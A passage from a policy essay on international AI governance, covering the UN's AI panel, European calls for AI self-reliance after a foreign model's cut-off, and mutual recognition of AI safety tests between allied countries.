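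The United Nations could help a little. Besides its Global Dialogue, it has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is supposed to provide evidence for national and regional policies. Oweke, who once represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, sees the Dialogue and the panel as a way to build consensus. But the panel's job is to assess existing research, so it can't replace a laboratory that tests the model a clinic is about to buy.

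### Does self-reliance make agreement harder?

The loss of Fable 5 in June 2026 gave many governments a new reason to want their own AI. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to Shamir. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warned that cut-offs of foreign services were becoming normal and called for European computing power, models and talent.

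If Europe became self-reliant in AI, it would need American approvals less and would have its own companies to protect. A French government that had spent billions on a national model might find it hard to admit that the model was dangerous. Supporters of self-reliance would be tempted to treat every foreign test as a threat to sovereignty.

Few countries can afford real self-reliance, however. Shamir points out that Meta alone will invest $125 billion this year, more than Germany's defence budget, and still trails OpenAI and Anthropic. Hosting American models in European data centres wouldn't solve the problem either, because the US government can give the company orders wherever its servers are. Most countries will therefore keep using foreign models, and will want to know when a foreign government may switch them off, how much notice they will get and how they can object. A European company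 that builds a good model will want to sell it in Japan without repeating its tests.

Shamir wants countries such as France, Britain, India, Japan and Canada to align their evaluations and incident monitoring, and to use their joint buying power. He expects their chip industries, testers and customers to give them some influence over Washington. That influence is real but slow to use. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines in a long dispute, but is unlikely to do so to restore a hospital's access to a model within days.

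Recognition of AI tests could follow the same path as recognition of electronics laboratories. In FCC (2026), the US Federal Communications Commission created a faster review for devices tested in the United States or in countries that have mutual recognition agreements with it, while China lost access. If the same happens with AI, Japan and Britain might accept each other's tests within a few years. But agreements among partners would be least useful for models from countries outside the group, where a warning or a recall would most need to cross a political divide.
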